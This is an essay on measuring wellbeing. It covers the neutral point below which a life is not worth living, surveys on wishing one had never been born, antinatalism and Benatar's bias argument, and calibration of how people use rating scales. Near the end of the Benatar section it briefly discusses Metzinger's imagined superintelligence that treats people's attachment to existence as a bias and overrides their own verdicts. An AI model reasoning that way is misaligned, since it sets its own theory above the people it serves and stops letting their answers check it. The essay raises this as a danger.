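Peasgood and colleagues used time trade-offs, a method from health economics. A respondent might say that six years in full health are as good as ten years in some worse state, which gives the worse state a value of 0.6. For a state worse than death, respondents in a common version of the method say how much time in full health would have to follow the bad state to make up for it. If five years in the bad state followed by five healthy years are only as good as dying now, the state is worth −1. If it takes nine healthy years to make up for one bad year, the state is worth −9. Someone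 who would refuse even a day in the state, however many healthy years followed, gives it a value of minus infinity.

Health economists have not agreed on how to handle such answers. *Drop Dead* (2020), a research paper from the Office of Health Economics, notes that negative values still have no accepted lower bound, despite considerable work on new methods. It questions whether health values need to be anchored at death. Dropping that anchor may be an option for comparing treatments that improve health, but a calculation that compares extending a life with improving one has to give death a value.

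The philosopher William MacAskill describes the Peasgood survey in the end notes to his 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*. About half of the respondents gave answers implying that no life, or at least no life on the ladder, is below neutral. A significant minority gave answers implying that a life at 0 is infinitely bad. It isn't clear how to get a meaningful average from these two groups, and the result may depend more on how the extreme answers are trimmed or capped than on what the other respondents said. In ten interviews from a separate part of the study, some people had evidently misunderstood the question.

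MacAskill gives the sample size as 70, while Dupret and Plant give 75 for Peasgood and 70 for IDinsight. The pilot report gives the same figures as Dupret and Plant, and it cites page 92 of IDinsight's published report for the 70. So 75 is very likely the right number for Peasgood. The rest of MacAskill's description doesn't fit IDinsight's study, in which a third of respondents, not half, rejected the idea of a life worse than death. He probably described the right study but got the sample size wrong, although he may have seen a draft that left out five people. The endnotes also date Peasgood's paper to 2009 in one place and 2019 in another. Dupret and Plant say that the paper, a source for official guidance on public spending, is "not available anywhere".

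The Treasury may also be applying this result to the wrong question. MacAskill says the respondents placed the neutral point on the Cantril ladder, but the Treasury uses the number for the life satisfaction question. In the experiment described earlier, Americans gave lower answers on the ladder than on the life satisfaction question, so a 2 on the ladder may correspond to more than a 2 on life satisfaction.

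### Confused answers and unfamiliar lives

Questions about the neutral point are hard to answer. Samuelsson and colleagues first tried their survey on 24 people and got nonsensical results, including many very high answers to the neutrality questions. They shortened the survey and simplified the wording, and the answers became much more reasonable. Even so, the median respondent in the pilot took only 12.5 seconds to decide when life would stop being worth living. Samuelsson and colleagues worry that some people imagined a bad patch rather than the rest of their lives, that some didn't really set aside their families, and that others felt it would be wrong to call any but the most miserable life not worth living.

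A larger survey suggests how common confusion might be. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 UK adults how important it was to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting scores. Afterwards, 21% said the questions made no sense to them at all. This group gave about the same weight to helping people whatever their score, while those who understood the questions gave considerably more weight to people with low scores.

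Confusion probably raises estimates of the neutral point. Suppose careful respondents would all say 1, and a fifth of the sample answers at random, with an average of 5. The overall average is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, nearly double the careful respondents' answer. A median is much less sensitive to random answers, and in the pilot the median was 0 or 1. But fear of dying and reluctance to call a life worthless probably lower the estimates, so it is hard to say whether they are too high or too low overall.

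British respondents also have very little experience of the part of the scale they are judging. Layard and Oparina cite official figures showing that only about 1% of people in the UK report life satisfaction below 2. They started their questions at 2 partly because lower scores are hard to imagine. The survey is supposed to measure how a life at 1 differs from a life at 2, but someone who normally answers 7 may have no clear idea of the difference.

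IDinsight's respondents were much closer to the bottom of the scale. The subgroup who answered the question about dying had an average ladder score of 2.21. Their answers are therefore more relevant to charities working in similar places, and the money involved is substantial. GiveWell directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*.

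But these respondents may have understood the ladder fairly narrowly. When they described its steps, they mostly talked about money and material goods, and much less often about health. Someone who thinks of the bottom step as having no money is answering a question about how poor they would have to be before they would rather die. It isn't surprising if they say that almost no amount of poverty is enough. They might give a higher number if asked how bad their life would have to be overall.

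IDinsight tested several methods in Kwale County, Kenya, before its main survey of about 2,000 people. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey* (2019) reports that the answers to other questions there were also highly sensitive to how interviewers framed them. GiveWell later gave more weight to saving lives, partly because of the main survey, but it warned against relying too heavily on the results. That warning applies even more to the 0.56, which came from only 70 people and one wording of the ladder question.

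### Years of poverty for a year of life

Another approach is to have people choose between lives instead of asking them about neutral points. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, surveyed nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them extra years, but paying for it would leave their household below the national poverty line for the rest of their life.

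Suppose the disease leaves someone 10 years and the drug adds 10 more. If they take it, they are choosing 20 years in poverty over 10 years at their current standard of living, so a year in poverty must be worth more than half as much to them as a normal year. If they refuse, it is worth half as much or less. By varying the numbers, Decerf and colleagues estimated *θ*, the share of a year's value that a person loses by being poor:

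*θ* = (*u*ₙ − *u*ₚ) / (*u*ₙ − *u*_d)

Here *u*ₙ is the value of a year for a typical person who isn't poor, *u*ₚ is the value of a year in poverty, and *u*_d is the value of being dead. A *θ* of 0 means that poverty takes nothing away from the value of a year, and a *θ* of 1 means that a year in poverty is no better than being dead.

The answers were very pessimistic about poverty. Across all countries, the mean of *θ* was 0.71 and the median was 0.95. Country means ranged from 0.56 in Nigeria to 0.80 in Colombia. In a second version, where the drug cost half of the household's income, the lower bounds were mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. Decerf and colleagues conclude that *θ* is plausibly between 0.5 and 1, and suggest 0.75 as a benchmark. At that value, losing a year of life is as bad as spending 1.33 years in poverty.

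These results held up in several tests. Neither showing people photographs of poor households nor reweighting the sample to correct for its high level of education made much difference. When Decerf and colleagues asked what other people in the country would choose, 67% of respondents said that most would rather live free from poverty and die at 50 than live in poverty until 75.

Decerf and colleagues didn't measure life satisfaction, so their results don't include a neutral point. It is possible to infer one with outside data, if life satisfaction is a linear measure of how good each year is. Rearranging the formula gives:

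*N* = *W* − *L* / *θ*

*W* is the score of a typical person who isn't poor, and *L* is the number of points that poverty takes away. IDinsight found that people with twice the consumption scored 0.4 steps higher on the ladder. Decerf and colleagues report that, in the median country, the typical income of people who aren't poor is 2.6 times that of the poor. That is about 1.4 doublings, so *L* is about 0.55. For someone with a score of 7, the neutral point is 7 − 0.55 / 0.75 = 6.3 with the benchmark *θ*, and 5.9 with a *θ* of 0.5.

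This is a very rough inference, and a neutral point of about 6 is hard to believe because it would be only a fraction of a point below the score of a poor person in the same country. More likely, respondents expected poverty to lower their life satisfaction by far more than 0.55 points. For the neutral point to be 2, a person at 7 would have to expect a fall of 2.5 to 3.75 points, several times the gap in IDinsight's data. Someone could reasonably expect a fall that large, since IDinsight compared people who were all poor already, while a person who permanently loses most of their income may also lose their home and their plans for their children.

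Children also complicate the inference. The drug would make the whole household poor, so a parent may refuse it to protect the family, and not because they judge that their own life in poverty would be barely worth living. Ruth's teenagers, who earlier gave her a reason to stay alive at a low score, would here give her a reason to die sooner. Asking respondents to choose for a person with no dependants would help to separate concern for the family from the respondent's judgment of the life itself.

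It would also help to ask more people who are poor. Respondents in Nigeria, the poorest of the seven countries, were the most willing to accept poverty in exchange for more years of life. Perhaps they had a more accurate idea of what poverty is like. Poverty may also have meant a smaller drop in income for them, since Nigeria's poverty line was about $950 a year and its average income was $1,250, compared with $16,800 and $83,660 in the US.

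Finally, the method can't show that poverty is worse than death, because Decerf and colleagues cap *θ* at 1. They don't think policy can treat a poor person's death as an improvement. This is a reasonable rule for governments, but it means the experiments assume, rather than test, that the neutral point is no higher than the typical score of poor people.

### How many people score below neutral

In What We Owe The Future, MacAskill tentatively suggests that something like 10% of the world's population have lives below neutral. He adds the roughly 5% of people worldwide who answer 0 or 1 on the ladder to the roughly 5% who answer 2, which puts about 10% at or below Peasgood's neutral point.

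If the neutral point is 2, people who answer 2 are exactly at it, and only 5% are below it. If it is 2.39 or 2.5, people who answer 2 are below it too, which brings the total to 10%. Because people answer in whole numbers, moving the cut-off from 2.0 to 2.1 adds everyone who said 2, about 400 million people. Moving it from 2.1 to 2.9 adds nobody.

A smooth curve avoids these jumps but can fit the low scores poorly. Curves fitted to ladder scores from 142 countries in 2020 put about 6% of people below 0.95, a compromise between the neutral point estimated from Ghana and Kenya and the British estimate. They put 10% below 1.4, 20% below 2.6 and half below 5.2. The 20% figure looks too high, because only about a tenth of people answered 2 or less in the data MacAskill uses. Estimates of how many people have bad lives therefore depend on the statistical method as well as the neutral point.

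They also depend on applying one neutral point to everyone. In Gallup's data for 2017 to 2019, women in Afghanistan averaged 2.54 on the ladder, exactly where Jamison and colleagues' respondents put the line between existing and not existing. None of those respondents lived in Afghanistan. IDinsight's respondents, whose scores were about as low as those of Afghan women, put the line at 0.56. By that standard, the average Afghan woman is about two points above neutral.

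Even with the right neutral point for each person, the share of people who score below it in one survey would probably be larger than the share whose lives are bad as a whole. Some of the lowest answers are errors. Others come from people who have recently been bereaved or lost their jobs, and whose scores will recover. Someone who answers 1 this year and 6 in most other years scores below neutral in this year's survey, but their life as a whole is well above it.

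## Surveys that ask whether people wish they had never been born

People can judge their whole life, and not just a bad year, when a survey asks whether they wish they had never been born. The question also avoids a numerical scale, so nobody has to decide what a 2 means or whether their 2 is worse than someone else's.

Few good surveys ask people whether they wish they had never been born. The main one is reported in *Do people think their lives are worth living?*, a 2021 working paper by the psychologist Lucius Caviola with Hoskin and Lewis, which MacAskill cites in *What We Owe The Future*. In the US, 9% of respondents wished they had never been born. When asked to compare the happiness and suffering in their lives, 40% said there was more happiness, 44% said the two were about even, and 16% said there was more suffering. The results in India were similar.

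The 9% may be too high, because careless answers can easily inflate a small share. If one person in ten answers a yes-or-no question at random, those people add five points to the share saying yes. A measured 9% would then mean that about 4% of the people who answered carefully said yes.

People understand the question in different ways. *Survey Results*, a 2016 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, reports an informal survey in which 1,090 readers chose between various kinds of suffering and not existing. Several complained that they couldn't make sense of someone who is generally unhappy but doesn't wish they had never been born. But if 16% of Americans report more suffering than happiness and only 9% wish they had never been born, at least 7% fit that description.

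The blog's readers were self-selected and unusually interested in philosophy, so their answers are weak evidence about the public. Among these readers, preferring suffering or death for themselves had almost no correlation with thinking it good to create new people. Someone's attitude to their own existence may therefore be a poor guide to their views on population ethics.

Surveys could also ask people whether they would live their lives again. Good data on this are even scarcer, and the answers would be hard to interpret. Someone with an excellent life might say no because once is enough, and someone with a miserable life might say yes because they hope to do better. The question would have to specify that everything happens exactly as before and that the person remembers nothing.

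In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked a much smaller version of this question, whether people would relive the worst day of their life in order to relive the happiest. Women were less willing than men. People who were less willing also thought that a good world needed a larger share of happiness, but the correlation was only 0.11.

### Regretting a life and wanting to end it

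Wishing you had never been born is different from wanting to die. Ruth, the teacher in the earlier example, sets the threshold for a life worth continuing at 2 and for a life worth starting at 4. If her life had always been a 3, she could without contradiction wish she had never been born and still want to keep living.

The two attitudes also concern different years. Suppose the neutral point is 2, and a man spends his first 40 years at 0 and his next 20 at 5. The first period is worth −80 WELLBYs and the second +60, so his whole life totals −20. At 40 he has good reason to regret having been born, but also good reason to look forward to the next 20 years. Someone with a happy past and a bleak future could be in the opposite position.

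Answers may also reflect respondents' concern for other people. A mother may be unable to wish she had never existed, because her children wouldn't exist either. A man who feels he has ruined his family's lives may wish, for their sake, that he had never been born, even though his own life has been fairly pleasant. To measure wellbeing, a survey has to ask respondents to set such effects aside, which many will find difficult.

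Surveys about wanting to die get much lower figures. *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish* (Hartog, Zomers and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 21,294 people aged 55 and over in the Netherlands. The survey asked whether "seeing no future for yourself, longing for death while not being severely ill" described the respondent at that moment, and 411 people (1.9%) said yes. After excluding those who reported very poor health, showed signs of severe depression or had felt this way for less than a year, Hartog and colleagues were left with 267 people (1.25%).

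Even in this group, the wish to die was often ambiguous. Only 36 people, or 0.17% of all respondents, described it as a wish to end their lives, and 49.1% of the group said they found life worthwhile at that moment. 79% of the group were under 75, many had considerable health problems, and a substantial minority had wished for death all their lives. This differs from the common picture in Dutch public debate of healthy, very old people who consider their lives complete.

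The 1.25% isn't directly comparable with the 9% of Americans who wish they had never been born. The Dutch respondents were older and lived in a different country, and the study excluded people with severe illness or depression. Still, the Dutch figure is lower, as one would expect if many people regret their lives but want to continue them.

These results also weaken the Treasury's argument for a low neutral point, which relied partly on how few people take their own lives. Most people with a lasting wish to die don't describe it as a wish to end their life, so the number of suicides must be a very poor measure of how many lives are below neutral. Counting everyone who longs for death would also be a mistake, since about half of them find life worthwhile.

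### The hours people would skip

Another approach is to ask about small parts of life and add them up. Killingsworth and colleagues (2020) contacted people at random moments and asked whether they would skip what they were doing if they could. Someone at work might choose to get through the afternoon on autopilot and become aware again at home, with the work done. People would have skipped about 40% of their waking time. After combining the answers, the researchers classed about 12% of people as wanting to skip their whole life.

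The 40% figure is less bad than it sounds. A person who skips 40% of a day with 16 waking hours loses 6.4 hours and keeps 9.6. The skipped hours would have to be 1.5 times as bad, on average, as the kept hours are good to cancel them out, and many of the skipped hours were probably just dull.

In the endnotes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill considers whether the study measures impatience instead. You might want to skip an enjoyable drive to a theme park because you will enjoy the park more. This is a mistake, since you will get to the park anyway and would only lose a pleasant drive. But it is a natural mistake, and if participants made it, the 40% figure would be too high.

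MacAskill relays two replies from Killingsworth. First, a smaller study got a similar figure by asking people to go back over their day afterwards, when they had nothing to be impatient for. Second, happier people skip much less. If people skipped an activity whenever something better was coming, happy and unhappy people would skip equally often, because everyone's day has better and worse parts.

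These replies show that impatience can't explain all of the skipping, but it could still explain some of it. If half of all skipping came from impatience and half from real dislike, happier people would still skip less. The first reply is stronger, but people who look back on a day may compare each hour with the best one and want to drop whatever falls short. So 40% seems like a reasonable upper estimate of the time people would rather not have experienced.

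### How many happy lives make up for an unhappy one

Judging a whole life from its hours, or a population from its members, requires deciding how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Caviola and colleagues studied this in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some constantly felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest constantly felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said that about 76% of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. A second group imagined that everyone had both kinds of experience, and said that people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

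Taken literally, this means three blissful lives are needed to make up for one life of torture. If 0 on a life satisfaction scale meant a life of torture and 10 meant a life of bliss, a neutral point of 2 would be very hard to reconcile with equal steps between scores. If a year at 10 were worth +8, a year at 0 would be worth −24, so each of the two steps below neutral would count 12 times as much as each step above it. A real answer of 0 usually describes something much milder than torture, so the actual distortion is probably smaller.

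Part of the three-to-one ratio may reflect torture being more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the happiness and suffering were both mild and exactly equal in strength. They told participants that an hour of each would feel neutral overall to the people in the imagined world. The average requirement fell to 62% of people, or 60% of the time. The most common answer was 51%. The 37% of participants who answered 50% or 51% gave suffering and happiness equal weight, while the rest pulled the average up.

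Another experiment suggests that these percentages aren't really exchange rates. Participants saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. Depending on which combination they considered, they gave these answers:

| People in the imagined world | Average share who must be happy |
|---|---|
| Mildly happy or extremely unhappy | 82% |
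| Extremely happy or extremely unhappy | 72% |
| Mildly happy or mildly unhappy | 65% |
| Extremely happy or mildly unhappy | 62% |

The last answer is very strange. If happy people are at +100 and unhappy people are at −1, happiness outweighs unhappiness once about 1% of people are happy, but participants asked for 62%. Perhaps they felt that most people in a good world should be happy, whatever the amounts involved. That is a reasonable ideal, but it is about fairness or majorities, so an analyst can't use it to work out how much one person's happiness is worth.

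Participants also judged whether adding one person to a world of a million neutral people would make it better or worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "equally good", adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. The distances from the midpoint, 1.06 and 0.92, did not differ significantly. Adding a neutral person scored 4.23, meaning it made the world slightly better.

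MacAskill cites this result as showing that people are as positive about creating a happy person as they are negative about creating an unhappy one. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is it good to make happy people?"* objects that the rest of the experiments suggest otherwise. The objection is good, and the rating scale may explain the conflict. One extra person barely changes a world of a million, so many participants may have raised their rating one step for the happy person and lowered it one step for the unhappy one. A seven-point scale can't easily show that the second change matters one and a half times as much.

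The people in these experiments judged imaginary lives more harshly than people seem to judge their own. They wanted a life to be happy at least 60% of the time. In the 2021 survey, 60% of Americans said their lives did not contain more happiness than suffering. By the standard for imaginary lives, most respondents had lives that weren't worth having, but only 9% wished they had never been born.

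Both surveys could still be right. The imaginary lives consist only of feelings, while a real person may also have a marriage, a garden, friends and a job they are proud of. If those things matter apart from how they make the person feel, a life with equal amounts of happiness and suffering can be well worth living. Alternatively, people may judge their own lives too generously.

### Antinatalism and dissatisfaction

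Antinatalism is the view that having children is morally wrong. Until recently, psychologists who studied it made up new questions each time, which made their results hard to compare. *Introduction and Validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)* describes four studies, with a total of 1,088 participants, that produced a standard set of questions. The researchers began with 22 statements based on the philosophical literature and cut them to the five that best measured a single attitude. A group of 99 self-described antinatalists from Reddit scored 2.8 standard deviations above the general population on the scale.

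In a separate sample of 297 people, those with lower life satisfaction agreed more with antinatalism. The simplest explanation is that people generalize from their own lives. But becoming convinced that life is mostly suffering could instead lead people to rate their own lives lower. Depression could also cause both low life satisfaction and antinatalist views, and earlier research had linked it to the latter.

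The correlation is mild evidence that satisfaction scores are related to how people value existence. It can't help locate the neutral point, because the correlation would be the same if everyone had answered the satisfaction question two points higher.

The scale also measures a moral belief, not a wish about one's own life. One argument for antinatalism is that nobody can consent to being born, which would apply even if every life were wonderful. An antinatalist who accepts this argument could be delighted to exist. But a woman who wishes she had never been born may still think her sister is right to have children, because she expects the children's lives to be better than her own.

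### Whether people overrate their own lives

David Benatar has two arguments that people often confuse. The first relies on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He claims that if someone never exists, the absence of their pain is good, but the absence of their pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. If this is right, surveys are irrelevant, since even a person with a superb life and one toothache would have been better off never existing. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, treats Benatar's position as an extreme version of the view that suffering makes human lives not worth starting.

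The second argument, from Benatar's 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*, is that bias makes most people think their lives are much better than they are. People remember good events more readily than bad ones, are too optimistic about the future, and stop noticing hardship as they adapt to it. They compare themselves with others, so they overlook the troubles that everybody has. Natural selection would favour such habits, because people who are glad to be alive are more likely to survive and have children. On this view, the fact that 91% of Americans don't report wishing they had never been born is what we would see whether their lives were good or bad.

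There is some evidence for such a bias. The research on the antinatalism scale cites a review by Moore and Fresco (2012), which found that people tend to see things too positively, and that depressed people do this less. But the review concerns people's accuracy about various aspects of reality, and someone can be too confident about passing a driving test without being wrong that their life is worth living.

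Stumpe (2024), in *Lives not worth living?*, makes a similar argument, but one step is weaker. Stumpe argues that evolution has shaped people to keep striving rather than stay satisfied, and that nostalgia then hides the hardships of the past. The point about nostalgia suggests that people overrate their lives, but the one about striving could just as easily suggest that they underrate them, since a person who always wants more may be dissatisfied with a life that is going very well.

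The main reply to Benatar is that people's verdicts on their own lives have special authority. Its strength depends on the theory of wellbeing. If wellbeing is life satisfaction, a person who is satisfied after full reflection can't be wrong about it in the way Benatar's argument requires. If wellbeing is getting what you want, then wanting to have existed counts heavily in your life's favour. A hedonist has to take the bias more seriously, because under hedonism the overall verdict is only evidence about feelings, and people can misremember how they felt.

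Even a hedonist can resist part of Benatar's argument. Someone who adapts to losing a leg and feels cheerful again really does feel better, so they aren't mistaken about their feelings. Adaptation would cause error only if they still felt awful but had stopped noticing, and it isn't clear how often that happens.

The skipping study partly tests Benatar's claim that people badly misjudge how their lives feel, because it asks about experiences as they happen, which leaves little room for rosy memories. If he were right, most people should want to skip most of their time. Participants would skip a lot of it, but less than half, and only about 12% came out as wanting to skip everything. The study can't rule out bias in these momentary answers too, but an argument that discounts them as well is hard to test, because no one's report could count against it.

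Someone who trusts the people who are glad to exist should also take seriously the 9% who aren't, and shouldn't dismiss them as depressed while assuming that cheerful people see their lives clearly. Depression can distort judgement, but it is also very bad to live with, and a person who has had it for 30 years may be right about how their life has gone.

The argument would become much more dangerous if a powerful AI system acted on it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has imagined a benevolent superintelligence that treats people's attachment to existence as a bias and corrects for it. An agent that reasons this way no longer uses people's answers to check its own theory of what is good for them.

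### Comparing regret with low scores

The share of people who wish they had never been born looks at first like a good match for the share who score below neutral. The figures from the different methods are fairly close together, apart from the one for wanting to die:

| What people reported | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wishing they had never been born | Americans, 2021 survey | 9% |
| A step of 2 or below on the Cantril ladder | People worldwide | about 10% |
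| Wanting to skip their whole life, inferred from single activities | Killingsworth and colleagues' respondents | about 12% |
| More suffering than happiness in their life | Americans, 2021 survey | 16% |
| A persistent death wish without severe illness | Dutch people aged 55 and over, Hartog and colleagues | 1.25% |

A sixth figure comes from Diener and colleagues (2018), whose work MacAskill discusses in the notes to What We Owe The Future. They found that 18% of people had more negative than positive feelings on the previous day, while 74% had more positive ones. But they counted a smile or a laugh as equal to a feeling of depression, which tilts the result toward the positive. The data also cover only one day for each person, and a bad day is very weak evidence of a bad life.

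The match between 9% and 10% is probably a coincidence, because the first figure is American and the second is global, and very low scores are much rarer in rich countries. If the US is at all like the UK, where about 1% of people score below 2, the share of Americans who wish they had never been born is several times the share who score below 2.

Data from India make the problem worse. Indians rate their lives much lower on the ladder than Americans do, so a far larger share of them should fall below a fixed neutral point of 2. Yet similar shares in the two countries said they wished they had never been born. Perhaps people judge whether their lives are worth having by local standards, in which case no single neutral point would work for both countries. Perhaps regret depends mostly on things like depression or a violent childhood, which a satisfaction score captures poorly. Or perhaps careless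 respondents added a few percentage points to both figures and hid a real difference.

Comparing totals can't settle this, because the totals come from different people. Suppose researchers asked 1,000 people both questions, and 100 scored 2 or below while 90 wished they had never been born. If all 90 were among the 100 low scorers, a neutral point of about 2 would fit the answers very well. If only 20 of them were, the totals would be the same, but 80 of the 100 people with supposedly bad lives wouldn't wish they had never been born, and 70 people with higher scores would.

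If a survey asked the same people about their life satisfaction and whether they wish they had never been born, researchers could calculate the share at each satisfaction score who wish they hadn't been. The score at which that share is half would be a reasonable estimate of the neutral point for having existed. A sharp drop in the share around one score would support using a single number as the neutral point. If the share fell only slowly from 0 to 10, satisfaction would be a poor guide to whether someone's life was worth starting, wherever analysts put the neutral point.

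Even a perfect match between life satisfaction scores and regret about being born wouldn't make regret the right test for every decision. An AI agent that allocates intensive care might count another year of life at a satisfaction score of 1 as a loss. A hospital checking the agent's recommendations should ask patients with low scores whether they want to go on living. A patient who wishes he had never been born may still want treatment, and his regret is no reason to deny it to him.

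## Calibration experiments: does one person's seven equal another's?

Scores are not comparable when people with equally good lives give different ones, as the imaginary Peter and Anna do. Researchers can look for such differences with calibration questions, which ask people to rate something that is the same for everyone, such as the darkness of a circle. If Peter rates the circle as darker than Anna does, he may also give a higher score than she would to the same life.

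### Shifters and stretchers

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, describe each person's scale use with two numbers. The shifter, *α*, is how far above or below other people someone tends to answer. The stretcher, *β*, is how widely they spread their answers. A person's report is then:

*r* = *γ* + *α* + *β*(*w* − *γ*)

Here *w* is the score the average respondent would give in the same state, and *γ* is the centre of the scale, which the researchers estimate at about 60 out of 100. The average respondent has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1, so reports *w*.

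Suppose the average respondent rates the darkness of a pale circle 3 out of 10 and that of a darker circle 7. Peter rates them 6 and 8, and Anna rates them 2 and 8. The average respondent's ratings differ by four points and Peter's by two, so his stretcher is 2/4 = 0.5. Anna's differ by six, so hers is 6/4 = 1.5. With *γ* set to 6, the shifters that fit their ratings are 1.5 for Peter and 0.5 for Anna.

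Peter now rates his life satisfaction at 7, and Anna rates hers at 5. Solving the equation for *w* gives:

- Peter: 6 + (7 − 6 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 5
- Anna: 6 + (5 − 6 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 5

Peter's and Anna's lives are therefore equally good on the average respondent's scale. If both lives then improve from 5 to 7 on that scale, Peter and Anna will both report 8. Peter's score will have risen by one point and Anna's by three, although their lives have improved by the same amount. This is a problem for the many studies that rely on changes in people's scores.

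The correction works only if people's scales are linearly related. This seems roughly true. When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one demographic group's average ratings of the calibration questions against another's, the points lay close to a line, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. But the points would also lie close to a line if everyone's scale were curved in the same way, so calibration can't establish that the steps on the scale are equal.

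### What 3,358 people did with circles and sliders

In 2022, Benjamin and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 5,970 who finished the survey, 3,358 passed the quality checks and gave the demographic details the analysis needed. They rated 33 aspects of their lives on sliders from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions. Nine were visual questions about how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region of an imaginary continent was. The other nine were vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary lives or situations) about memory, access to information and crime.

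People who rated the shapes higher also tended to rate their own lives higher. The correlation was only 0.12, but it is hard to explain except by differences in how people use the scale, since the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with how anyone's life is going. For the vignettes, the correlation was 0.39.

The vignette result is less convincing than it looks because the researchers told respondents to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same, so happy people were rating happier lives than unhappy people were. In a later survey, the researchers dropped that instruction and asked about other people's lives instead, and the correlations hardly changed. People probably fill in missing details from their own lives even without being told to.

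Scale use varied a lot. The shifter had a standard deviation of 7.9 points out of 100. On a 0 to 10 scale, a person one standard deviation above the average and a person one standard deviation below it would give answers about 1.6 points apart when both are at the centre of the scale. The stretcher had a standard deviation of 0.29, so about 95% of people had a stretcher between 0.4 and 1.6. At those extremes, the same improvement would raise one person's score four times as much as the other's.

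Some of this variation was related to demographics. Married people gave higher ratings, as did people who often attended religious services. Those who attended more than once a week had shifters about 3.3 points higher than those who never went, other things equal. Unemployed people centred their answers much as full-time workers did but had stretchers 0.13 higher. Still, demographics explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% of the variation in stretchers.

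Correcting each person's score, as the example does for Peter and Anna, doesn't work in practice because the estimates for individuals are too noisy. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, nearly as large as the true variation between people. If Peter's stretcher were estimated at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the formula would put his life at 1 rather than 5. An AI agent that corrected each patient's score before allocating treatment could easily add more error than it removed. Benjamin and colleagues instead correct averages, variances and correlations for whole groups.

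### Which conclusions changed

The commonest use of wellbeing data in economics is to estimate how much better or worse off one group is than another, holding other characteristics constant. These are some of the estimates before and after correction, in points out of 100:

| Characteristic | Life satisfaction, before | Life satisfaction, after | Freedom from anxiety, before | Freedom from anxiety, after |
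|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |
| College degree | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| One step more religious attendance (six levels) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The correction made little difference to life satisfaction. For anxiety, it halved the apparent benefit of religious attendance and cut that of marriage by a third.

The reason is where the average answer falls on the scale. Demographic groups mostly agreed on calibration questions with an average answer near 70, but many differed on questions with an average near 55. The sample averaged 66 for life satisfaction and 54 for freedom from anxiety. Peter and Anna likewise agree about the darker circle and disagree about the pale one.

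This makes the result for life satisfaction less reassuring for global charities. The people they help often score between 2 and 5 out of 10, well below the range where American groups happened to agree, so scale use may matter more at those scores.

Measures of inequality changed much more. The variance of life satisfaction fell from 662 to 274, so the standard deviation fell from about 26 points to 17. Removing random error in people's answers accounted for roughly four-fifths of the reduction, and correcting scale use accounted for the rest. Many studies report effects in standard deviations, and by this estimate those effects are too small by a factor of about 1.5.

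There is some evidence that the correction works. Respondents rated how tall they were from 0 to 100 and separately gave their height in feet and inches. A difference of one standard deviation in actual height was associated with a difference of 0.49 standard deviations in rated height before the correction and 0.85 after it. For weight, the figure rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The method also removes random error, which must account for some of the improvement.

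### Whether circles can stand in for lives

A good calibration question has to meet two conditions that are hard to satisfy together. Everyone must perceive the same thing in it, and people must rate it the way they rate their own lives. Circles largely meet the first condition, though eyesight and screens differ. But someone could rate circles exactly as other people do and still be more generous when rating lives.

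To measure how much variation in scale use is missed by questions about circles, Benjamin and colleagues gave 701 people 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. About three-fifths of the variation was common to all the topics. The rest was specific to particular topics, so a correction based on general scale use would miss it. A life satisfaction vignette would better capture how people use the life satisfaction scale, but people are less likely to agree on what the vignette describes.

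In The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), two wellbeing researchers, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, review the paper, and both give it 95 out of 100 overall. Kaiser, who also worked on the Happier Lives Institute's pilot, doubts that any single question can meet both conditions, and would like to see the method compared directly with older ones and tested outside an American online sample. Kaiser thinks the most important finding, which the paper doesn't emphasize, is how little the correction changed the results for life satisfaction.

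Prati's main concern is that the method adds questions to a survey. It needs at least two calibration questions, because it estimates two numbers for each person. A large national survey has little room even for two, and it isn't clear how well the correction performs with so few. Prati suspects that the need for extra questions is one reason vignettes haven't caught on in 20 years.

Benjamin and colleagues put off a detailed reply until they finish revising the paper, but they singled out the question of how few calibration questions are enough. The revision will add data from the Understanding America Study, a large representative sample of Americans, and the Unjournal plans to evaluate the paper again when the revision appears. The new data should settle whether Mechanical Turk workers are unusual among Americans, but they won't establish whether the correction is also small in Kenya or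 Japan. Kaiser's workshop slides, *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2026), list other cultures, poorer countries and standard national surveys as open questions.

### John and Carry in ten countries

The older way to compare how people in different countries use the scale is to ask them to rate the life satisfaction of someone described in a vignette. In one European survey, 64% of Danes but only 16% of French people said they were very satisfied with their lives. Life seems unlikely to be that much better in Denmark, so in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?*, Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2011) used vignettes to test whether Danes give higher ratings to the same life.

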